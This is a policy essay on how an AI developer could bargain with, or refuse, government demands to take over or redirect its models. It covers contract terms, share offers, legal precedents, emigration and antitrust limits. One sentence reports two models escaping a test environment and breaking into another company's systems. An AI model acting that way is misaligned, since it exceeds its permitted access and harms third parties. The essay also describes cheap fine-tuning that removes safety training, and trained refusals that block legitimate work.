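Bargaining can continue after a government has made a demand or imposed a punishment. Anthropic was still negotiating with the Pentagon on the day it received notice of its designation, and it made its June commitments under an order that had taken its best models off the market. A developer that expects to negotiate under such pressure should rank its conditions beforehand and decide what it would concede to get each one, because it may have only a few days to negotiate and could otherwise spend them on internal disagreements.

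### Seven conditions worth asking for

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on expert interviews to propose seven features that would make a state-run project safer. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the state should run one, and addresses her advice to whoever designs it. A developer could use her list as a set of demands, but would have to turn each feature into terms that hold up in a dispute.

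The courts would offer only limited help. A company that sues the US government for breach of contract can usually win money, but not an order to keep the promise. Standard federal contracts also let officials cancel for the government's convenience, and the government then pays for work done but not for the profit the company expected on the rest. Secrecy makes the courts even less useful, because the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that when state secrets prevent a judge from deciding a contract dispute, the court should leave both sides where they stood.

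In practice, a developer can enforce its terms only while it still has something to withhold, such as the next model or the staff who run the current one. It could deliver in stages, each conditional on the government having kept its word. But a clause that let the company suspend service mid-operation would give officials the reliability argument they won with in the D.C. Circuit. It would be safer to withhold only future deliveries.

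1. Information escalation. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they scaled up training by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would use a channel like CRITIC, the US system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command. A contract could list the capabilities and the tests, and name a company officer with clearance to receive every report. The company could enforce this while its own people ran the tests, but after a handover it might never learn that a report was missing. Better legal protection for whistleblowers would need an act of Congress.

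2. Pause protocols. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, and longer halts would need more senior approval. At each stage, such as before training or before internal use, the team would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet produce watertight evidence for models much more capable than existing ones, so she expects pauses. An agreement could let the company choose the designated person and extend its delivery dates during a halt. That would work until officials could appoint somebody else.

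3. Board oversight. A civilian board of technical experts would approve each larger training run and each new internal use of a model. The closest precedent for its membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board can only recommend, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding powers, which Congress would have to grant. In the meantime, a contract could make the board's approval a condition of the company's next delivery. After a handover the company would depend on the members' independence, which is far from secure. President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025.

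4. Audit and risk monitoring. One team would check that the project followed its own rules and look for dangers the rules had missed. Another would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage and have no part in deciding what to do about it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, like the one who examined the rebuilding of Afghanistan. A contract could name outside evaluators and guarantee them clearances and access. The company couldn't protect an inspector general from dismissal, though. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge who later found that he had broken the law declined to reinstate those who sued.

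5. A geopolitics division. A separate office would track China's progress and plan for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, stolen weights, and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. It has to be separate because the people building the AI could exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. A developer could ask for regular briefings and a role in the plan for stolen weights. It could enforce almost nothing else here, since judges rarely interfere in foreign policy, so this would be a sensible condition to give up in exchange for another.

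6. A verification project. A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty to limit AI, including chips that refuse forbidden work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of such chips would take about 18 months. The research is less sensitive than the models, so it could happen outside the secret project and with foreign partners. A contract could fix the budget and the number of engineers each side supplies. This is the easiest of the seven to protect, because the company could continue the research itself if the government stopped paying.

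7. A plan for automated research. The project would limit what AI systems may decide and put a hard cap on how much they may speed up research. If AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. The plan would also list safety research for the AI systems to do. An agreement could state the cap, reserve computing power for safety work and give the company access to the logs. Once the company lost that access, it couldn't detect a breach, and officials who believed China was close behind would be strongly tempted to commit one.

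A developer that could win only two of these terms should probably choose the pause protocol and the outside evaluators, because both put named people inside the project who would notice a broken promise. It should ask Congress for the board, since a contract with a government department can't create a regulator with power over that department.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Some offers aim to make a takeover less likely. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes giving powerful people around the world a financial reason to defend the developer. The company would sell shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Shares might carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and the company could reserve those with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries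 that accept a framework for responsible AI. The US government could still regulate the company, including by stopping it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Bostrom expects investors to doubt such promises, so he suggests ways to deter breaches. Governments could write the promises into treaties, and the company could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. In his boldest version, a group of countries would hold cryptographic keys, and American data centres would stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending their approval.

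These technical measures would face obstacles under American law. Export controls could stop the company from sending weights abroad, and a large foreign shareholding might expose it to emergency economic powers. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a foreign-controlled off switch would probably prompt a supply-chain designation. Wide share ownership is more practical. A president might hesitate to seize a company in which many American pension funds and allied governments had invested.

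Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than a national project, because a project owned by Americans alone would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. A national project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal share, while worldwide share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and Bostrom concedes that people who feel left out could come to resent the company. That resentment could create the demand for public ownership that the model is meant to prevent.

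No developer has adopted the full model, though Bostrom thought in June 2025 that existing arrangements already resembled it. A stock market listing would bring a developer closer to it, but the government's promises matter most here, and officials have not made them.

### Shares for the American public

Altman has offered the government a stake in OpenAI. He first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS described in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth AI brings. By July the talks were about a 5 per cent stake, and he wanted other leading developers to give the same. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (Irish Times, 2026) described the talks as being at an early stage.

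At the $850 billion valuation reported in June, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or roughly $320 for each American household. Households might wait a long time for a dividend, because OpenAI's documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

Bernie Sanders wants far more. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to ordinary Americans, and have votes and board seats, which Sanders says would let the government block decisions that could harm the public. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the companies would surely argue in court that the tax was really a seizure. A fund with half the votes could come close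 to controlling a company, so the bill would be a form of nationalisation rather than a way to avoid it.

The Trump administration's version is much vaguer. On 5 June Trump said he had spoken to all the companies about a "partnership" with the American public. Officials had discussed having companies voluntarily hand over shares, with the returns used for public purposes such as payments to households. Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* on 22 June that Trump was still exploring the idea. There appears to have been no agreement by early December.

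David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposed state ownership. He warned that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that officials could use AI to watch citizens and enforce conformity. His objection applies more strongly to Sanders's voting shares than to a small non-voting stake. But a small stake might grow, because it would establish that the government may own part of an AI developer.

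A company that gives away shares for protection should get that protection in writing, but the reported terms don't include any promise to the companies. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make profits. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) also notes that the offer comes as Washington scrutinises the misuse of advanced models and who benefits from the industry's huge valuations.

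Without a written promise, the government's stake would be a weak deterrent. If coercion cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, a government that owned 5 per cent of the company would lose $8.5 billion on paper. That would embarrass the Treasury, but it wouldn't stop a defense secretary who thought the country's security was at risk.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

In late July 2026, employees of several rival developers used *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI research done by AI could move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that no company or country would slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they signed as individuals and didn't commit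 their employers to anything.

The signatories also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed the statement, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer had endorsed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026).

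Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress. In September Amodei went further and proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported in mid-September that major developers backed the call and policymakers had mixed reactions.

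The discussion had moved on to legislation by 2 December, when *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Amodei's follow-up. Amodei's principles for a law covered risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and industry-wide pacing.

Rules of this kind could strengthen every developer's position. If all developers had to admit outside evaluators, officials couldn't avoid the evaluators by switching to a rival, and each company would be in the position where the state can concede 40 rather than 30. The rules would also give a worried government an option short of a takeover. But tools that let officials slow an entire industry would also let them slow one company they disliked, so developers should want the law to specify who may use the tools and on what evidence.

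### Whether concessions invite more demands

The main objection to bargaining is that officials will treat each concession as the starting point for the next demand. In jhallard's scenario, the government first gets an existing model on its own terms, then asks for the latest one, and then orders the company to retrain it. Events in 2026 give the objection some support. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and was discussing a gift of shares by the summer. According to Nolan, it still had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided the model had capabilities like those that had worried them in Anthropic's.

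Refusing didn't spare Anthropic either, so the comparison between the two companies doesn't show that concessions cause further demands. In both cases, officials seem to have reacted to what the new models could do. A developer can also choose concessions that don't make the next demand easier. For example, it can offer early testing, which it can end if officials abuse it, rather than a copy of its weights, which it can't take back.

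The second half of the objection is that a sovereign can break its promises. Governments sometimes have to pay when they do. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks in return for rescuing failing ones. But money would not give a developer back control of its model. Even a claim for money requires a promise from an official with legal authority to make it, so a friendly remark from the White House would not be enough.

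A better reply is that officials will usually keep a promise while they need the other side. Suppose, using the same illustrative figures, that the developer's conditions reduce what the state gets from 100 a year to 80. If officials break their word, the state gets 100 that year, but the developer stops cooperating willingly and the state gets only 70 a year from the rival afterwards. The state gains 20 once and loses 10 in every later year, so breaking the promise leaves it better off only if officials expect to need the developer for less than two more years.

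Automation undermines that reply too. If forced cooperation became worth 85, officials would do better to break the promise in the first year and every year after. Handing over the weights and the staff would have much the same effect, since the developer would have nothing left to withhold. A company that relies on the state's continuing need for it should therefore get its most important conditions into law while that need lasts. A later Congress could repeal them, but only by an open vote, whereas an official can quietly ignore a contract.

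## The case for refusing, and what refusal can achieve

Bargaining only makes sense if the developer would do the work on some terms, and a few demands may be ruled out on any terms. Suppose officials told a developer to adapt its model to read everyone's private messages and list the people who criticise the president. That would be unacceptable even if an elected government asked for it, paid generously and set up an oversight board.

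Courts have occasionally judged businessmen this way. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five associates, partly for using forced labour. It acquitted four of them on that charge because the Nazi state had imposed the labourers on them and would have punished refusal. It convicted Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss despite the same coercion, because they had sought more labourers than the state required.

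AI makes refusal by companies more important. A government that wants to do something monstrous has always needed many people to help, and some of them refuse or talk to journalists. If AI does the work of analysts and soldiers, the developer may be one of the few parties left who can refuse.

Refusal can also discourage unlawful orders. People under secret surveillance don't know about it and so can't sue, and often the company that received the order is the only outsider who has seen it. If companies always comply, officials never have to defend their orders to a judge and have little reason to stay within the law. This is a strong argument for challenging doubtful orders, but a much weaker one for defying a court that has upheld an order.

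### Complying under protest

The least risky form of refusal is to comply under protest, but a company can also contest an order before obeying it if the law allows time. A judge can suspend a government order almost immediately with a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts up to two weeks. Rozenshtein notes that courts sometimes grant one within days. The company must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that a suspension is fair and in the public interest.

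In 2007 US officials ordered Yahoo to help them monitor, without individual warrants, users they believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused, arguing that this violated its customers' Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The government took the dispute to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets behind closed doors. According to ODNI (2014), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, the court ordered Yahoo to comply on 25 April 2008.

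Yahoo appealed and asked for a suspension in the meantime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014) proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo did not comply within 24 hours of losing that request. The Washington Post calculated, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that 12 weeks of such fines would have added up to Yahoo's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion. The court refused the suspension on 9 May. Yahoo's compliance report (2014) records that it began complying on 12 May, the day its lawyers received the ruling. Yahoo lost the appeal in August.

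Yahoo's challenge achieved a little. The appeals court accepted that a company may argue for its customers' rights. It upheld the surveillance partly because of the existing safeguards, and this gave officials a reason to keep them. Congress added more safeguards in July that year, before the appeal ruling, so Yahoo probably deserves little of the credit for those.

The public knew almost nothing of this until 2013, when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked details of the surveillance. Yahoo then asked the court to publish the records, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government had by then shown documents from the case, with the court's permission, to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, so Yahoo's defeat had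 made it harder for them to refuse.

Apple did better in 2016, in a public dispute. The FBI couldn't unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and on 16 February a judge ordered Apple to help. Apple had already supplied the data it held. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, objected in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the FBI now wanted the company to write a new version of the iPhone's software without important security features. He called this software "too dangerous to create" and argued that it could unlock any number of phones.

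Apple asked the judge to cancel the order and never had to choose between obeying it and being held in contempt. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside company had found a way into the phone, and a week later it told the court that it no longer needed Apple. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that this company had been almost 90 per cent of the way to a solution before the government went to court. The FBI unit that held the phone hadn't made sure that colleagues who worked with the company knew what the unit needed.

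Some officials had wanted a precedent as much as the data. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reports that a senior FBI official had regarded the phone as "the poster child case" for getting into encrypted devices, though it turned out to contain only information about the attacker's work.

The government didn't get a precedent in New York either. In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (2016), Judge Orenstein refused to make Apple bypass the passcode on another phone. He held that the 1789 law the government relied on didn't let a court force Apple to work for the government against its will (ZwillGen, *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data*, 2016). The government appealed a week later but gave up in April after somebody supplied the passcode (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *In re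 Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*).

An order to retrain a model would resemble Apple's case, because the company would have to make something new, while an order to hand over weights would resemble Yahoo's. A developer that handed over its weights under protest would gain very little from winning in court later, because a judge could tell officials to delete their copies but couldn't be sure that they had. Its lawyers would need to get the order suspended before the handover. They would have less time than Yahoo's lawyers, who argued for five months before any court told the company to comply, because wilfully disobeying a Defense Production Act order is a crime from the start.

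### Withdrawing a product or closing a service

A company can also stop offering whatever the government wants to use. The best-known example is Lavabit, an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In the summer of 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one account, and a court ordered Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, to hand over encryption keys that protected every user's account. He supplied the keys on 11 printed pages in type too small to read. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. Levison gave in after two days, then shut Lavabit down on 8 August.

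The FBI had the keys but no new email to read with them. Levison had lost his business, and prosecutors reportedly suggested that closing it might also have broken the court's order, though they never charged him. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding. It didn't decide whether the demand for the keys was lawful, because Levison, who had gone to an early hearing without a lawyer, hadn't properly raised his objections in the lower court.

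Silent Circle, another provider of secure communications, closed its email service a day after Lavabit. It had received no demand, so it was in a much safer legal position. A frontier developer is likewise generally free to stop selling a model that nobody has ordered it to supply, as long as it honours its contracts. Once the developer receives a valid priority order, withdrawing the model would look a lot like disobeying it.

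Closing down suits a small business with a single owner. Levison could shut Lavabit quickly, but a frontier developer's directors have to consider investors who put in billions and customers who have built the model into their own software. Closing the company also would not destroy the weights, and officials could demand them from whoever was winding it up.

A developer could more easily withdraw only from government work, giving officials enough notice to find another supplier. This would keep it out of uses it considers wrong and make it harder to accuse it of abandoning troops during an operation. The state can respond as it did to Anthropic, by excluding the company more widely than the dispute required and buying from another supplier.

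### Restrictions trained in before a demand

A company can't enforce contractual limits on a model's use if it can't see what officials are doing with the model. A restriction trained into the model doesn't require this oversight, because the model itself refuses the task. If the company trained in the restriction before any dispute and sells the same version to everyone, it can also truthfully say that it has no unrestricted product to supply. Officials would then have to order the company to make one, and their legal authority to do that is weaker.

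Training is lawful, but it offers little protection against a government that has the weights. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government could spend far more.

Restrictions therefore last longer if the company keeps running the model itself. While negotiating with the Pentagon in February 2026, OpenAI wanted to run its models only in the cloud, not on devices such as autonomous weapons, according to a source in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). It also wanted to keep improving its monitoring and to have researchers with security clearances track how officials used the models.

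Trained restrictions are also imprecise. A model asked to translate a thousand messages cannot reliably tell whether they came from enemy soldiers or from protesters in Ohio. If the developer trains it to refuse whenever it might be helping with surveillance, it will refuse plenty of legitimate intelligence work. Restrictions that blocked government tasks helped the Pentagon win in the D.C. Circuit, so a developer should train in only the few restrictions it would defend in court, and test how often they block acceptable work.

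It should also tell the customer about them. The dissenting judge in that case thought that openly enforcing a restriction was nothing like sabotage. But a hidden restriction that made the model do certain military tasks badly would be sabotage. It could expose staff to prosecution, and it would endanger anyone relying on the model's answers.

### When staff refuse

American law gives officials almost no way to force researchers to work, so staff can lawfully refuse by resigning. Most American employers can dismiss staff who stay but turn down an assignment.

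During the Manhattan Project, resignation had no visible effect on the bomb. When the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos in late 1944, security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of planning to help the Soviet Union. He could show that much of it was false. The officers let him go on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. The project lost one physicist, and his colleagues never heard the argument that might have persuaded some of them to leave too. Rotblat spent much of the rest of his life working against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

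Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried persuasion instead. A committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, finished a report on 11 June 1945. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of international observers. When Franck joined the project, he had secured a promise that he could put his views to senior officials if the United States got the bomb first. He took the report to Washington but did not get to meet the war secretary. Within days, a panel of four leading project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

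The physicist Leo Szilard then organised a petition, which 70 scientists in Chicago had signed by 17 July. It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent it through official channels, which led to General Groves. It reached the war secretary's office only on 1 August, and Truman apparently did not see it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army classified it.

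The scientists had more influence once the bomb was public knowledge. Hundreds of them lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. The lobbying came too late to affect how the United States used the first bombs.

AI researchers could speak publicly in 2026. As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, Google and OpenAI employees published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter asking their leaders to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. The total later reached 856 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to Slashdot. The organisers, who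 said they belonged to no AI company, had verified that every signatory worked at Google or OpenAI.

OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the day after the letter appeared. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal and said the two issues "deserved more deliberation than they got". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. OpenAI tightened its contract within days, but it was also losing customers and facing public criticism, so nobody can say how much the staff influenced the change.

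Google staff had achieved more in 2018. Thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan notes, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

People who sign a letter give up little, and managers know it. Managers would probably take a smaller group more seriously if its members did work that nobody else could do and said in advance what would make them leave, though automation weakens their threat to leave.

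### Leaving the country

A developer might think of moving abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that the president could stop it and probably would. The argument runs as follows:

1. To escape American pressure, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. If it went on renting computers from US cloud companies, Washington could still control it through them.
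2. The president can block the move without a vote in Congress. Shipping chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them, and emergency economic powers can freeze transactions with foreign parties. Anyone who disobeyed could go to prison.
3. The company couldn't leave secretly. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to coordinate. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions. Any bank or shipping firm that helped would be breaking the law as well.
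4. Leaving the assets behind would cost the company its place at the frontier. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Washington could also press chipmakers not to supply the company, and international banks would avoid it to protect their American business.
5. Officials of both parties regard AI leadership as a matter of national security, and a departure would be enormous news. The president would be under pressure to act at once.

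Redwood adds that blocking a developer from leaving is legally much easier than nationalising it. If so, a developer that waits until a takeover looks likely would probably be unable to leave. The June 2026 order against Anthropic suggests that the government could act quickly, since the Commerce Department restricted two models in a single evening.

One reply is that the courts might not allow this, since the Supreme Court rejected most of Trump's emergency tariffs. Redwood answers that tariffs are taxes, whereas this would be an outright restriction. That seems right, because the emergency law is meant for blocking transactions. Even if a court disagreed, the government could still use export controls.

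A better reply is that the researchers could leave without the company. Redwood concedes that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but thinks what they carry in their heads wouldn't be enough to compete. jhallard, who regards tacit knowledge as much of a developer's value, would presumably give them better odds. They would still need an enormous number of chips, so their chances would depend heavily on whether a foreign government paid for the chips and could get them past American export controls. Their former employer could also sue over trade secrets, and export law covers technical know-how as well as hardware.

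A company could also build more of its operations abroad over several years, as Bostrom suggests. Redwood expects a backlash against even a gradual move, but admits it couldn't find good figures on where each developer's computing is located, so a company with large foreign sites might have more options than Redwood suggests.

Even a successful move might not solve the problem. A developer that settled in Paris, for example, would be subject to France's requisition powers. It would also lose its right to sue in American courts over much of what the US government did to it, and those courts protected part of Anthropic's business in 2026. Moving makes sense only if the company has good reason to trust the new government more than the American one.

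### Destroying the weights

The most drastic refusal would be to destroy the model. A company may normally delete its own property, and developers retire old models all the time. But different legal rules apply once officials have demanded the weights, or once the company expects a demand.

Destroying something that a court has ordered a company to hand over is contempt. Deleting records to obstruct a federal investigation, or any other matter within a federal agency's authority, carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the matter has not formally begun. Damaging national-defence material to obstruct the country's defence also carries up to 20 years. Nobody has tested whether model weights count as records or defence material, so an executive who destroyed them could be risking decades in prison. Shareholders could also sue the directors for destroying the company's most valuable asset.

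Destroying the model would also achieve little. If rivals had similar models, officials would go to them. The destroyed model would soon have been out of date, and the company would still have the data, code and staff to train a replacement, which officials could then demand. By then the company would have lost the public argument, and a president who wanted to seize its laboratories would have a much better excuse.

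Destroying a model could matter if its developer were far ahead and nobody could repeat the work for years. But a government that believed this would probably have put guards on the data centre already, and might act sooner if it heard that the company was considering deleting the model. The developer could address the same worry lawfully and much earlier by not training a model it would be afraid to let the government have.

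### When a rival says yes

All these forms of refusal are weaker if another company will do the work. Suppose the government can turn to four developers, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, so the government has a 59 per cent chance of finding a supplier. With eight developers, the chance that all refuse falls to 17 per cent.

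Real companies watch one another, so a refusal by the market leader makes it easier for others to refuse, but it also leaves a contract for a competitor to win. Staff warned in their letter that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". On the Friday of Anthropic's deadline, Altman told his staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, and that night OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon.

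A company that refuses alone can still delay the government, particularly if the replacement is worse or needs months of testing before soldiers can rely on it. The delay gives judges, journalists and Congress a chance to act. Refusing also keeps the company from doing the wrong itself, which may be reason enough for those who think a use is wrong whoever orders it. But to prevent the use, the company needs its rivals to refuse as well.

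### Why rivals can't simply agree to refuse

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives who make one can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

Antitrust law can apply even when the customer is a government. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more, and the city gave in. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even if the cause was worthy. AI developers who objected to mass surveillance would have a better defence, because they wouldn't be asking for money. In 1982 the Court held that the Constitution protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi by Black residents seeking equal rights. But those residents weren't competing with one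 another for business, as AI developers are, and a court could regard limits on use as part of what the developers sell.

Good intentions may not help much either. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding by engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably prevents officials and judges from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the experts think AI companies need no exemption from competition law, but many would welcome official guidance on what the companies may do together.

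A lawsuit over slowing AI development shows that the risk is real. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports for the Associated Press that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in California on 18 September, on behalf of paying customers nationwide. The subscribers say that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

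The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. As Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the case rests largely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman had said that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before starting work. Competing companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately, so the plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement.

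A joint refusal to serve the Pentagon would give plaintiffs a similar argument and the government a strong motive to bring its own case. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, already doubted that the companies were sincere in asking for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration also distrusted the request, seeing it as an attempt to keep out competitors.

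Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Companies can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act's provision for voluntary agreements wouldn't help with a joint refusal, because the government is very unlikely to sponsor a refusal of its own request.

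The safest course is for each developer to set its red lines independently and publish them before a demand arrives. The Supreme Court held in 1919 that a company acting independently may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. Rivals can read the announcement and make their own decisions, but their executives shouldn't discuss it with one another or promise to follow.

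Staff letters also need some care. The subscribers' complaint cites the July statement by employees of several developers as an early sign of coordination. The letter "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together". If both companies had refused the Pentagon the next morning, a plaintiff's lawyer would surely have quoted the letter as evidence of coordination.

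## Whether a company may refuse an elected government

Some of the disagreement over whether to join, bargain or refuse is about facts, such as how well a government would guard the model weights, and the rest is about who has the authority to decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's leaders, so many people think a developer has no right to tell elected officials how they may use AI.

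### The argument for deference

The argument starts from the claim that officials who answer to voters should decide how a country defends itself. Anthropic largely agrees. In a statement of 5 March 2026, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Amodei wrote that no private company should be involved in operational decisions, because "that is the role of the military".

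The second premise is that a company takes over some of this role when it sells the military an important tool and limits its lawful use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, called the company's position "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, he said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that the Pentagon would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" beyond what Congress had passed. Rozenshtein (2026) makes a similar point in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, writing that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then say which missions it could fly. He nevertheless later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

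Amodei answered that the red lines ruled out two broad kinds of use and left individual operations to commanders. This doesn't help his case much, because whether to field autonomous weapons at all is a bigger question of defence policy than whether to fly a particular mission.

The last premise is that nobody elected the company. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mowshowitz quotes, imagines that Anthropic is the first to build a superintelligence that obeys its makers. Amodei would then be "the Emperor of Earth". Smith thinks no state could be expected to give up its monopoly on force. His argument doesn't depend on trusting the officials in charge, since he also calls Hegseth "a thug".

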